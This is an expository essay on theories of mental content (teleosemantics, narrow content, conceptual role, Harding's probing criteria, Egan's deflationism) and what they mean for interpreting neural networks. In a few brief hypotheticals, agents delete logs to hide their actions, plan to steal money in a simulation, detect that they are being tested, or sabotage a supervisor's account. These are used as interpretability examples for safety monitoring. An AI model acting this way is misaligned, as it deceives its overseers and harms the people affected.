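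A training set with no cows at night is harder to interpret because, as one commenter on the dialogue points out, selection would never have worked against firing at them. A defender of teleosemantics can reply that only the responses to horses reduced the network's errors, so only horses explain why the direction exists. But each of those horses was also "a horse or a cow at night", so the reply works only if the explanation must refer to horses rather than the wider category. The same difficulty arose with Pat's mislabelled files. The commenter suggests looking at future selection instead. If a friend corrects the person at the window and the person stops making the mistake, the earlier response was a malfunction. This suggestion doesn't help with a network whose weights will never change again.

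Philosophers call this the indeterminacy problem, and *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to solve it. Bergman thinks defenders of teleosemantics could accept that some representations have indeterminate content, just as some words are vague. A researcher could then report that the direction in the network trained without cows at night represents horses by day, and that nothing settles whether it is wrong about cows at night.

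Training also scores a network's final output, not its individual directions. Another commenter notes that a network could recognise objects perfectly using parts that each respond to "horse or night cow or submarine", as long as other parts resolved the ambiguity. So a researcher can't assume that a direction has the same function as the whole network. She could save copies of the network during training, switch off the direction in each, and see which photographs the network then gets wrong. If the new errors are almost all on horses, she has some evidence that training kept the direction because it helped the network recognise them.

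### Shea's task functions

Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory, varitel semantics, starts from what a system achieves. Salay (2021) explains in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them* that a task function is something the whole system does and can do in more than one way. A task function matters for content when the system pursues an outcome robustly, despite obstacles. For example, a rat may reach food by the shortest route, a longer one, or a detour around something it wants to avoid. A thermostat doesn't qualify on Salay's account, because it has no other way to reach the result if a part breaks.

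An internal state has content when it correlates with something and the system uses that correlation to perform its task. Shea writes that the correlations that matter are those that "unmediatedly explain a system's performance of its task functions". Patterns of activity in the rat's brain, for example, might correlate with places in the maze, and this could explain how it gets to the food by different routes.

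This gives a reason to prefer the weaker correlation in the illustration. Suppose the network guides a robot that brings horses into a stable and finds another way when a gate is closed. When the direction fires, the robot goes to fetch the animal. It brings in 490 horses because the direction correlates with horses. It also brings in 45 cows, which count as failures. The correlation with "horse or cow at night" is closer, but it doesn't explain any successes beyond those that the correlation with horses already explains. A researcher following Shea would need to know what the robot reliably achieves, what has kept it achieving this, and how the direction contributes. She could not learn all of this from the photographs and the activations.

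Salay doubts that Shea's theory shows that internal states really have content. She argues that Shea compares representational explanations with a weak rival, a description of each local cause in turn. Dynamical systems theory, which describes how a system's state changes over time, can explain some goal-directed behaviour without representations. If she is right, calling the robot's state a horse representation may only be a useful way to describe it, though a researcher could still use that description to predict when the robot will fetch a cow.

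### Finding the error in predictions

A commenter on the dialogue thinks error doesn't require purpose. On this view, whether someone has mistaken a cow for a horse depends on what they expect, such as what a flashlight will reveal or how the animal will react to a carrot. A person who confidently expects a horse and then sees a cow was wrong, whatever evolution selected for. If the person instead thought brown fur and black-and-white patches equally likely, "horse or cow at night" might accurately describe their state.

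This suggests a test that doesn't require training records. johnswentworth describes a network that removes noise from images and might turn a grainy cow into a horse. A researcher could look at what the network draws when the horse direction fires. If it confidently draws a horse every time, it is treating the state as *horse*. In the illustration, 45 of the 535 firings, or about 8%, came from cows. A network that treated the state as *horse or cow at night*, and had no other information, would give a cow a probability of about 8%. The researcher would still need to know what was in the original scene to tell whether a particular drawing was wrong.

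The proposal works best for networks that make predictions someone can check, and less well for a classifier that only outputs a label such as "horse". Someone who thinks content depends on function could also ask why the image network's output, a grid of numbers, counts as a prediction about the scene. The natural answer is that training scored those numbers against clean photographs. That answer relies on the output's purpose, though the researcher may not have to find a separate purpose for each direction inside the network.

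### Functions from training on text

The examples so far have involved photographs, but language models learn mainly from text. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a computer that manipulates symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more symbols, never to the things the symbols are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same problem for the lists of numbers inside language models. Their "vector grounding problem" is whether these numbers can be about anything outside language without a human to interpret them.

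They distinguish reference to the world from other things that researchers call grounding, such as links between words and sensory images. Linking a word to an image does not explain what connects the image to the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues that the problem remains unsolved but agrees that reference is the kind of grounding that matters here.

Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for reference. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a process of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They think the first condition is easy to meet because people who deal with the world wrote the training text. Mandelkern and Linzen gave a similar reason in discussing "Peano".

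The second condition is harder to meet, because the first stage of training rewards only the prediction of the next token. If a mistaken author wrote "The capital of Australia is Sydney", a model that predicts "Sydney" has done exactly what training rewards. Petersen similarly says in the dialogue that a model that outputs "the earth is flat" may be doing a good job "by its own lights", since its job is to predict text. On this objection, the functions of a model's states concern only text, so nothing in the model could be wrong about Australia.

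Coelho Mollo and Millière answer by distinguishing a model's proximate function, which is to predict tokens, from its ultimate functions, which are what it achieves by predicting tokens. Goldstein and Levinstein also think the objection would wrongly imply that people can't have thoughts about trees, since natural selection favoured human brains for their effects on survival and reproduction. Representing trees may have helped people survive, and representing the world may similarly help a model predict text. These replies show that prediction could give rise to functions that involve things outside text, but showing that it has requires evidence.

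The clearest case is preference tuning, which comes after the first stage of training and in which developers adjust a model using people's choices between pairs of answers. Suppose judges always choose the more accurate answer, such as "Canberra" over "Sydney" for the capital of Australia. Training makes the preferred answers more probable and the others less probable. States that carry information about the facts help the model give the preferred answers across many questions, so training tends to keep them. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states acquire the function of tracking facts, and that a model can have such states even if it still makes many mistakes.

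The argument is weak when judges share a false belief. They will reward the false answer, so the states that training keeps might have the function of tracking what judges believe. This is the disjunction problem again, with "true" and "true or widely believed" replacing the two labels for horses. To tell these two possibilities apart, a researcher would want to know how the judges decided, for instance whether they looked answers up.

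The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod also objects that preference tuning is a small addition to training and doesn't explain why models are so capable, so it would be odd if it determined whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that content and ability are separate, since simple animals have states with content and a system could produce impressive output without them.

They argue more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough. Each situation can be described in many ways, so it can be more efficient for a model to represent the situation than to memorise the descriptions. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of Othello moves. Probes could read the state of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers changed the activations to flip a piece from "yours" to "mine", the network's predictions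 changed to match the altered board.

These results make it plausible that training selected the states for tracking the board. But the list of moves fixes the position of every piece, so a sceptic could still say that the states track a complicated property of the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière also expect such cases only in certain domains, since few subjects have rules as strict as a board game's. In a 2026 blog post, they add that a network's contents may not match human concepts, because its training was so unlike human learning. The label "horse" on a probe might then be the closest available match for something people have no word for.

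On this theory, training a network on images doesn't guarantee that its states refer to what the images show. The network CLIP is a doubtful case because its training scored it only on matching pictures with captions. Giving a language model a robot body also doesn't help establish reference unless the robot's successes and failures change the model's weights. A researcher who wants to know whether a state is about horses should therefore ask what training rewarded, as well as whether the training data included images of horses.

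Because content depends so much on history on this theory, two models with identical weights can differ in content. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained one. Its states would represent nothing, though even a little training would begin to change this. They also imagine a model that has only been trained to predict text but ends up, by chance, with the same weights as one that has also had preference tuning. Any states that refer to the world only because of preference tuning would do so in the tuned model but not in the other. Researchers could tell the two models apart only by checking their training records.

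## The case that internal role is enough

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, two models with identical weights can differ in content because their training differed. But both models would give the same output for every prompt, apart from differences due to random sampling. A developer who wants to predict a model's behaviour could reasonably ask why the difference in content matters. Internalists think it doesn't, at least for explaining the model's behaviour, so they look for a kind of content that the two models share.

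### Methodological solipsism

Fodor defended this approach in a 1980 paper, "Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology", which appears in the anthology *Mind Design*. Putnam had earlier used the term "methodological solipsism" for an assumption he rejected. Fodor assumed that mental processes are computations, which depend only on the form of a representation (roughly, its shape) and not on its truth or what it refers to. He called this the formality condition.

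Fodor's example was a program by the computer scientist Terry Winograd that moved blocks around on request and reported where they were. The blocks did not exist, but the programmer had arranged the computer's memory as it would have been if they did. Fodor said that all the program's beliefs were false, but this made no difference to what it did. He also accepted that psychology, on this approach, can study belief but not knowledge, because nobody can know something false.

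A neural network literally meets the formality condition. Layer eleven, for example, receives only numbers computed by earlier layers. If one user reports a real fire and another invents one in exactly the same words, the network computes the same activations for both.

Fodor also argued that explanations of behaviour need to describe things as the thinker represents them. Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta, who is his mother. He courts her because he thinks of her as Jocasta, and he would act very differently if he thought of her as his mother. We therefore can't reliably predict what he will do if we know only which woman he wants to marry. Similarly, suppose an AI agent plans to delete the account of "user 17" and has no information that user 17 is its supervisor. A decoder that outputs "the agent plans to delete its supervisor's account" has identified the right account, but it may lead a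 monitor to expect sabotage from an agent that is unaware the account is its supervisor's.

Fodor did not think that internal states determine what a thought is about. A computer might answer a baseball question by printing "Robin Roberts, who won 28", but he denied that its computations make these words about Roberts. When a person thinks about Roberts, he supposed, some causal relation between the two makes the thought about Roberts. He doubted that psychologists could ever study such relations, because they would first need a finished science of everything people think about. This worry is less serious for interpretability researchers, because they can usually recognise the things a model represents, such as horses, without a complete science of them.

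### The argument from causal powers

Fodor published a more direct argument in 1987. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out roughly like this:

1. Mental states cause behaviour by virtue of their contents.
2. A thing's causal powers depend only on its intrinsic properties, so exact duplicates have the same powers.
3. Exact duplicates can have different wide contents.
4. So the contents that explain behaviour are narrow, and duplicates share them.

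On this view, a fair comparison of Oscar and his double puts both in the same surroundings. So it's no objection to step 2 that Oscar can get water by turning on a tap and his double on Twin Earth can't. An astronaut on the Moon may lift a weight that someone on Earth can't, but this doesn't mean the astronaut is stronger. The wildlife agencies in Alberta and Sweden could make a fair comparison by swapping their copies of the model. Each copy would then do exactly what the other had done, so whether its "elk" state represents a wapiti or a moose doesn't help explain its output.

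Burge rejects step 2. He agrees that causes act locally, but he thinks scientists often identify causal powers relative to a normal environment. For example, scientists could reasonably distinguish a heart from a similar organ that pumps waste, even if a surgeon could replace one with the other. Fodor himself weakened step 2 in 1991, and by 1994 he no longer thought narrow content was important for psychology.

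Burge's reply shows that a science can classify things by their surroundings, but it doesn't show that anyone needs such a classification to predict a network's output. The internalist argument is stronger here for networks than for people, because engineers can actually swap the copies. But it doesn't establish that duplicates share *content*. They share every weight and activation, but a list of 10,000 numbers isn't by itself a claim about elk, so an internalist still has to explain what the shared content is.

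### "The clear liquid around here"

One option is to replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here". Oscar and his double could both have this description in mind, and it would pick out H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Chalmers suggests using such descriptions to interpret AI systems, and thinks that doing so usually loses little explanatory power. But the words in the description may have wide content too. "Liquid" has a technical meaning that may not match how things look, and replacing it with another description may only introduce more words with the same problem.

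Chalmers (2002), in *The Components of Content*, defines a thought's narrow content in a way that doesn't depend on finding the right description. The definition uses scenarios, which are complete ways the world might turn out to be, as far as anyone can tell by reasoning alone. Each scenario also marks a person and a time, so the thinker can treat it as a hypothesis about where she is. For each scenario, we can ask whether the thinker should accept the thought if that scenario is actual. The thought's narrow content is the whole pattern of answers.

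In one of his examples, Oscar and his double each think "There is water in my pool". The table compares the narrow content of this thought with its two wide contents, with the pool kept the same throughout.

| Lakes nearby contain | Pool contains | Narrow content (both men) | Oscar's wide content | His double's wide content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2O | H2O | True | True | False |
| XYZ | XYZ | True | False | True |
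| XYZ | H2O | False | True | False |

The men's wide contents differ in every row, because one requires H2O in the pool and the other requires XYZ, but their narrow content is the same. If either man accepted that the local lakes had always contained XYZ, he should conclude that water is XYZ and then look for XYZ in the pool.

On this definition, narrow content can be true or false, because the thinker's actual world matches one of the scenarios. Critics had objected that it could be neither and so wasn't content. The definition also covers words whose meaning a speaker leaves to others. Burge's patient uses "arthritis" for whatever his community calls arthritis in both versions of the story. Likewise, if both copies of the wildlife model represent "whatever people here call an elk", a decoder that returned this description would be right in both countries. A ranger who needed to know which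 animal to expect could look up the local usage.

The definition is harder to apply to a network than to Oscar, because it depends on what a thinker *should* conclude. An image classifier can't consider scenarios, but a researcher could describe them to a language model and record its verdicts without needing facts about the actual world. If the model gave a strange verdict, though, she would have to decide whether it had reasoned badly or had an unusual concept. This is much like deciding whether a state that responds to a cow at night represents *horse* and is mistaken, or represents *horse or cow at night* and is correct.

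The definition also ignores some important differences between thoughts. Reasoning alone can establish both that 2 + 2 = 4 and that pi is irrational, so both thoughts are true in every scenario and have the same narrow content. A decoder that reported only narrow content couldn't show which theorem a model was trying to prove.

### Conceptual role

Conceptual-role semantics defines narrow content differently, by identifying a state's content with its role in reasoning and decision-making. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, proposed it as a foundation for cognitive science. Suppose a system uses an unknown symbol, "\*". When it accepts P and accepts Q, it tends to accept P\*Q, and when it accepts P\*Q, it tends to accept P and to accept Q. It seems reasonable to conclude, without looking outside the system, that "\*" means "and". Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual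 Role*, notes that a role also includes the effects a thought would have had in other circumstances. A researcher can study these effects more easily in a network than in a person, because she can run the network on as many inputs as she likes.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that many ordinary concepts work this way. A postage stamp could be made of clear glass, too small to see, or larger than a house. Intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. People can recognise all of these as stamps without having considered them before, because a stamp is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. When credit cards appeared, people knew at once that they could use them to buy stamps.

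If this is right, a model that has learned how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery already has part of the concept. Piantadosi and Hill think it could learn these relations from text because human concepts shaped the text, much as someone can work out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements. They conclude that researchers can find out what a model means only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not from its training data or objective. Teleosemantic theories imply instead that a model's training helps determine what it means.

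In a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps an underwater cable and learns to imitate one of the two people using it. It can send sensible messages about coconuts but couldn't pick one out. Piantadosi and Hill reply that the octopus lacks only the part of the concept that covers what coconuts look like. Similarly, someone who doesn't know that water is H2O couldn't identify it by its chemistry. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists this reply alongside Mandelkern and Linzen's view that models inherit reference from a linguistic community.

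However, a state's internal role doesn't always determine what it represents. Suppose part of a network has two inputs and one output, each either high or low, and the output is high only when both inputs are high. If high means "true", this part computes "and". If high means "false", the output is false only when both inputs are false, so the same part computes "or".

The rules for "\*" avoid this problem by referring to what the system accepts. But a researcher then has to work out which internal state counts as acceptance. Chalmers discusses the principle that a system desires something roughly when it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. This constrains beliefs and desires only in combination. An agent that deletes a log file may want to free up disk space and believe the file is useless, or it may want to hide its actions and believe the file would expose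 them. More tests could help, such as giving the agent plenty of disk space and seeing whether it still deletes the file.

If meaning depends on internal role, it is also hard to say when two systems mean the same thing. If every inference involving "stamp" is part of its meaning, learning the new price of a stamp changes that meaning slightly, and the change spreads to "letter" and "payment". Strictly, a probe trained on last month's version of a model could then never find the same content in this month's version. Counting only the most important inferences would avoid this, but someone would have to explain how to identify them.

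Finally, it is unclear where a role ends. Philosophers call a role "short-armed" if it stops at a system's inputs and outputs, and "long-armed" if it extends to the things that cause the inputs and that the outputs affect. Oscar and his double share a short-armed role for "water" but not a long-armed one, since only Oscar's extends to H2O. Piantadosi and Hill allow that reference is an optional part of a concept's role. When reference is part of the role, examining relations among internal states can't be enough. Without reference, the role is short-armed and doesn't by itself show what would make a thought true. Block left open whether a short-armed role is a kind of content or only helps to determine content.

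### Newman's objection

Much of the evidence that language models have the right conceptual roles comes from structural matches. In one study, researchers gave models prompts containing colour words and compared the activations with a standard map of colour space. Similar colours produced similar activations, to a modest but statistically significant degree. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, examines whether matches like this could give a model's states their content. A structural match requires the pattern of relations among internal states to preserve a pattern of relations among external things, but the two kinds of relation can be quite different. In a rat's brain, for example, cells that respond to neighbouring places are strongly connected, so connection strength corresponds to closeness in space.

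A network's structure alone probably can't show what the network represents, though an internalist might hope it could. The reason comes from an objection that the mathematician Max Newman made to Bertrand Russell in 1928. Suppose four activations lie in the order A, B, C, D along some direction. Any four things, such as Lima, a teapot, the number 9 and Napoleon, can be put in a list, and the relation "comes earlier in this list than" then gives them the same structure as the activations. So the claim that something in the world shares the activations' structure implies little more than that the world contains at least four things.

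*Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) replies that Newman's objection works only against someone who claims that *some* relation matches. A researcher can instead specify the relation beforehand. If she predicts that the activations for ten cities will lie in order of latitude from south to north, only one of 3,628,800 possible orders fits, so a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The objection also doesn't apply to the experiments in *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025), which compared the arrangement of activations with a specified relation, whether two mentions concern the same entity. The match scored about 0.9 when different entities shared a name and about 0.8 when one entity had several names, on a scale where chance is 0.5. But specifying the relation requires external facts, such as the cities' latitudes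 or which mentions concern the same entity.

A match may be a by-product even if it isn't a coincidence. Writing about colours has a structure similar to that of the colours themselves, so a model could match colour space while using only facts about text. Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence, which means that its processing must be sensitive to the internal relation and its success must depend on how closely that relation matches the external one.

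There is some evidence that a model's answers are sensitive to its internal states. Researchers found that a model answered "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland because certain layers added a particular vector to the activation. Adding the same vector in a prompt about China made the model answer "Beijing", although this kind of intervention had no effect in 37% of cases.

Determining what counts as success is harder. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but that few people hear about it and nobody retrains the model. The answer "Warsaw" is then a failure if the model's task is to name capitals, but still a success if its task is to continue text as people would. Williams thinks that training history determines which task a model has, and that preference tuning favours the task of giving true answers. So although his account starts from internal structure, applying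 it requires facts about training, just as applying a teleosemantic theory would.

### Thought logging and three replies to externalism

Chalmers draws on more than internal role in his work on propositional interpretability. He proposes "thought logging", which would record as many of a system's attitudes to propositions as possible over time. A log for a chess program might show the goal of winning, a judgement with a probability of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. A more ambitious log would also record the system's reasons.

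The idea resembles a 1974 thought experiment in which the philosopher David Lewis asked how someone could work out a man's beliefs, desires and meanings from all the physical facts about him. Engineers have nearly all the corresponding facts about a network, though nobody has them all about a person. They still need a theory that connects these facts with content. Chalmers finds two main principles in existing theories. Information principles, such as Dretske's, base a state's content on what the state correlates with, while use principles base it on what the state leads the system to deal with. Information seems to work well for perception and less well for concepts such as *democracy*. Use works better for abstract concepts but often leaves their content indeterminate, so theorists increasingly combine the two.

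Externalism is a problem for thought logging because a log based only on a network's computations could miss part of what its states represent. Chalmers offers three replies:

- **Add facts about the environment to the interpreter's input.** This accepts externalism. However, researchers may not know in advance which facts to include, and some may be unknown.
- **Record only narrow content.** Chalmers thinks this may be enough for many purposes of interpretability.
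- **Combine the two.** The log would use facts about the environment where they are available and descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" elsewhere.

Only the second reply is internalist, and even a researcher who accepts it may need external facts as evidence. She would probably learn that a state represents "the clear liquid around here" by noticing that it responds to descriptions or pictures of water. The combined approach seems the most practical, because it would let the Swedish wildlife agency add *moose* to the log without making the whole log depend on someone knowing the local word for every animal.

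### What narrow content could tell a safety team

Narrow content would be most useful for finding out what a system is trying to do. Developers often test agents in simulations, where an agent may manage imaginary bank accounts, much as Winograd's program moved imaginary blocks. If the agent's goals had only wide content, it might be unclear whether a plan to steal simulated money was the same plan it would form in a real bank. Narrow content makes the plans easy to compare, because an agent with the same weights and input would represent "move the customer's money to an account I control" in both settings. If the input revealed the simulation, the agent's narrow content could change, and a good log might then include "this is a test".

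The log could not show whether the agent was right about that, or whom a plan would harm. Suppose two copies of an agent receive identical messages, supposedly from a hospital administrator, asking them to delete a folder of patient records. One copy is in a simulation with invented patients, while the other is in a real hospital and its message came from an impostor. Both logs would contain "delete the records, as the administrator asked". An investigator would have to check the folder and trace the message to find out that one copy was about to destroy real patient records on a stranger's orders.

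## The case that content is relative to a task or an explanatory purpose

A researcher who wants to explain a particular mistake may not need to know whether externalists or internalists are right about content. She can choose a task, such as sorting grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and look for the internal states that help or hinder the network's performance. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns this approach into experimental tests. Frances Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* defends the more radical view that scientists assign contents partly to suit their own purposes and could, strictly speaking, explain the system without them.

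### Harding's three criteria

Harding divides a network at one of its layers. The upstream system turns an input *s* into an activation *h*(*s*) at that layer, and the downstream system turns the activation into an output. The task *D* is a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. The researcher also picks a property *Z*, such as part of speech, for which each input has a true label.

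One of her examples is BERT, a language model that researchers have trained further to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose it wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. To test this suggestion, we need to know what it would be for BERT to take a noun for a verb. Harding proposes that a network's activations represent a property if they meet three criteria:

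1. The activations carry information about the property.
2. The network uses that information to perform the task.
3. An activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

She doesn't offer these as a complete theory of representation. She hopes that supporters of different theories, including teleosemantics and conceptual-role semantics, can adapt them.

### Measuring information

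Harding measures information with a standard quantity called mutual information:

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

Here *H*(*Z*) is the entropy of the label, or how uncertain we are about it before seeing the activation, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The second term is hard to calculate directly when activations contain thousands of numbers, but it is never higher than a probe's expected cross-entropy loss, the probe's average penalty under the log-loss rule. The mutual information is therefore at least *H*(*Z*) minus the probe's loss.

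Suppose half the words in a test are nouns and half are verbs, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. If a probe's average loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about part of speech.

### Testing use

A researcher can test whether BERT uses the information by removing some of it and checking whether the output gets worse. But she doesn't know how the downstream layers extract part of speech from the activation. Harding proposes using probes as stand-ins for those layers. A probe qualifies if it predicts the labels well and could plausibly match how the downstream layers extract the information. For example, she might accept only linear probes that are no larger than necessary.

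An intervention *a* satisfies what Harding calls the "ablate" condition if, for every qualifying probe *g*,

*H*(*g*(*a*(*h*(*s*)))) > *H*(*g*(*h*(*s*)))

The intervention must make every qualifying probe less certain. Nobody can train them all, so she suggests training several and treating them as a sample.

The intervention must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. Otherwise, the output might get worse because the intervention also disturbed other information, such as whether the word was plural. If two properties are so closely correlated in the training data that no intervention can separate them, Harding thinks it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent.

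Finally, the output must get worse in the way we would expect. A referee of her paper gave the example of a model that continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If removing information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, the model probably uses that information. If the model instead switches to "was" 99% of the time, its output may be worse, but not for the expected reason.

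### Testing misrepresentation

A "modify" intervention pushes the predictions of all the qualifying probes towards a label the researcher chooses, again leaving other properties nearly unchanged. It is a "correct" intervention if she chooses the true label. If correcting an activation improves the output in the expected way, Harding concludes that the activation misrepresented the property.

The table uses invented numbers to show how the tests might turn out for BERT, assuming for simplicity that all the qualifying probes agree. The researcher tests for use on a sentence that BERT classifies correctly, because removing a mistaken reading might improve the answer. This rules out "John danced waltzes across the room", which BERT gets wrong.

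| Intervention | Sentence | Probe's probability of "noun" | BERT's probability of "grammatical" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate "carols" | Mary sang carols at the party | 0.95 → 0.50 | 0.90 → 0.60 |
| Correct "waltzes" | John danced waltzes across the room | 0.10 → 0.90 | 0.20 → 0.80 |

In the first test, the entropy of the probe's prediction rises from 0.29 bits to 1 bit, and BERT becomes less confident in a correct answer. This suggests that BERT uses part of speech to perform the task. In the second, the researcher moves the probe's prediction towards the true label, "noun", and BERT's answer changes from wrong to right. This supports the explanation that BERT had treated "waltzes" as a verb. If its answer had not improved, she would have to reject that explanation for this layer, though she could still test others.

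*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a real experiment of this kind, on sentences where a model had failed to make the verb agree with its subject. Changing the model's activations to shift a probe's predictions towards the true labels improved the model's accuracy. The paper treats such improvements as evidence that Harding's third condition holds.

### Where the true labels enter

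The researcher needs true labels to train the probes and to decide which ones are successful. She also needs to know which sentences are grammatical to tell whether an output has improved. To correct the activation for "waltzes", she must know that it is a noun. The inequality in the ablate condition depends only on how certain the probes are, not on the true label, but it applies only to probes that have already matched the labels well.

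These labels describe the input sentence rather than its subject matter, but they are still facts external to the model. "Waltzes" is a noun in this sentence because of how English speakers use the word, not because of anything in BERT's weights.

Instead of correcting an activation with a probe, researchers sometimes replace it with one from another sentence, such as the activation for a word that is clearly a noun. This avoids using a label for "waltzes" in the intervention, but Harding points out that it assumes the network represented the other word correctly.

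### Is a stipulated task an external fact?

Harding stipulates the task, which lets her avoid Coelho Mollo and Millière's question of whether a language model's states can be about the world without a human to interpret them. She argues that her project doesn't depend on the answer. If models can represent the world, someone still has to find out which features of it they represent. If they can't, describing them as representing things may still help researchers explain and change what they do.

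The question she sets aside remains open. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, an abstract for a 2026 conference talk, notes that networks learn mainly from texts and photographs that people produced. Their states might therefore represent only how certain people represent the world. This possibility matters little for parts of speech, which are properties of text, but more if a decoder's output is supposed to be about patients or bank accounts.

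Stipulating a task can also replace facts about training. Earlier, only the training history could settle whether an image network that responded to a cow at night was a horse detector making a mistake or a farmer's alarm working properly. Using Harding's approach, a researcher could evaluate the same activation relative to each task:

- If the task is to label horses, changing the activation so that the probes no longer read it as "horse" improves the output. The activation misrepresented the cow.
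- If the task is to raise an alarm for horses and for cows at night, the same change makes the output worse. The activation did not misrepresent the cow.

These results are compatible, and the researcher can get both without the training records. Her choice of task is not a fact about the network's history or surroundings. But once she has chosen a task, she usually needs external facts, such as whether the animal in the photograph was a cow, to decide which outputs are good.

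The researcher could avoid relying even on these facts by counting an output as good if it matches the network's original output. An ablation might still show that a property affects the output. But the network could never be wrong by this standard, so correcting an activation could never improve its output. To find misrepresentation by Harding's method, she needs a standard of success that the network can fail to meet.

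Someone also has to decide which task is relevant. A farmer thinking of buying the network will care about how well it works as an alarm, whatever its designers intended. The choice is harder with language models, because text prediction, preference tuning and users' prompts each give them a different task. Harding notes that researchers may want to explain how a model performs a task that nobody trained it for.

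### What relativity to a task leaves out

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that task-relative claims about representation explain too little. A map of Toronto helps its owner travel between any two points in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Similarly, a network's representation of a feature should help explain its behaviour in every task where the feature matters. Yetman therefore holds that a state represents a feature only if it supports "robust" behaviour related to that feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances.

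This is a serious limitation for safety work. Suppose researchers show that an activation represents "this is a test" relative to a set of exam questions. They still wouldn't know whether the model uses the same activation when it writes software for a customer. They could repeat the experiment with other tasks and report where it succeeds. This would provide some of the generality Yetman wants, but only for tasks similar to the ones they tried.

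Yetman also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, because accurate representations don't always lead to success. A driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. This isn't a problem for Harding's test, since the map has no error to correct. But suppose the map is also misprinted, with north and south reversed, so the two mistakes cancel out. Correcting the map would then make the driver get lost. Similarly, if later layers compensate for an error in an activation, correcting the activation could make the output worse, and the test would miss the misrepresentation. Harding writes that misrepresentation usually harms performance, but not always.

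Yetman gives another example, a map that is accurate only about highways. A driver who uses only highways will do as well with this map as with a perfect one, so Harding's test would find no error relative to that driver's task. Chalmers instead treats the possibility of misrepresentation as a condition that any good theory of content must satisfy, not as something that helps determine content. A theory could then count the map's side streets as wrong even if nobody drives on them.

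### Egan's deflationary view

In Harding's account, a researcher picks a task and a property, and experiments then show whether the activations meet the criteria. Egan thinks purposes also help determine which property a state represents. She regards vehicles as real structures with real effects but thinks scientists assign their contents partly for convenience.

On Egan's view, the scientific explanation of an ability, which she calls the "theory proper", describes the mathematical function a system computes and the structures and processes that compute it. It also has an "ecological component", which covers facts about the normal environment, such as which conditions reliably occur with which internal states. She thinks this is enough to explain why the system succeeds and sometimes fails. She calls a statement like "this state represents flies" an "intentional gloss" on the theory. It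 connects the mathematics with the ability scientists wanted to explain and helps them keep track of what the parts do.

Egan's example is a frog's fly-catching state, which raises the same problem as the toad's because it occurs with flies, frog food, and small dark moving things. Egan thinks teleosemantic theorists will not settle which of these it represents without considering what they want to explain. A scientist studying the frog's role in its environment might choose *fly*, while one studying its visual system might prefer *small dark moving thing*. Once a scientist has chosen *fly*, the state misrepresents anything else that triggers it. Egan writes in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* that states have accuracy conditions "only relative to a pragmatically motivated gloss".

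Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that scientists need content to find the vehicles. Neuroscientists look for a signal that correlates with something, such as a feature of a stimulus, and provisionally treat the signal as representing it. They then refine their ideas about the signal and its content together. This also describes probing fairly well, because a researcher could not have found the "horse" direction without photographs labelled "horse".

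The problem may be worse for networks. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a simple algorithm often matches a trained network only after researchers translate the activations, for example by rotating them. The vehicle for "the two shapes are the same" may then be quite abstract, and researchers might never identify it unless they already had that content in mind.

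Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that the variables in these experiments are "objective determinants of content, not content itself". She includes the relation between a vehicle and such a variable in the theory proper. So discovering that a direction responds to horses would be part of the science, and only calling it a representation of horses would be a gloss. Under this form of deflationism, researchers still need to check a decoder against the world.

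### Can a gloss be wrong?

A gloss can be wrong if it doesn't fit the facts. Egan gives the example of interpreting a system's states as representing Dow Jones share prices. That interpretation would be justified only if the states tracked the market, which would require a causal connection between the states and the prices.

For the wildlife model's copy in Sweden, "wapiti" is also a bad gloss, because it predicts the wrong animal on the road. Externalists could disagree about whether the copy or the probe was wrong, but a deflationist can reply that there is nothing more to find out.

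It is harder to say what is wrong with a gloss when several fit. In the earlier illustration, the direction's responses to cows at night are mistakes if the gloss is "horse" but correct if it is "horse or cow at night". If the choice between the two depends on one's purpose, a company that wants to advertise a reliable product could choose the second after seeing the results. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that pragmatism "without discipline can become an excuse for vagueness". A sensible precaution would be to state the purpose and choose the gloss before running the test.

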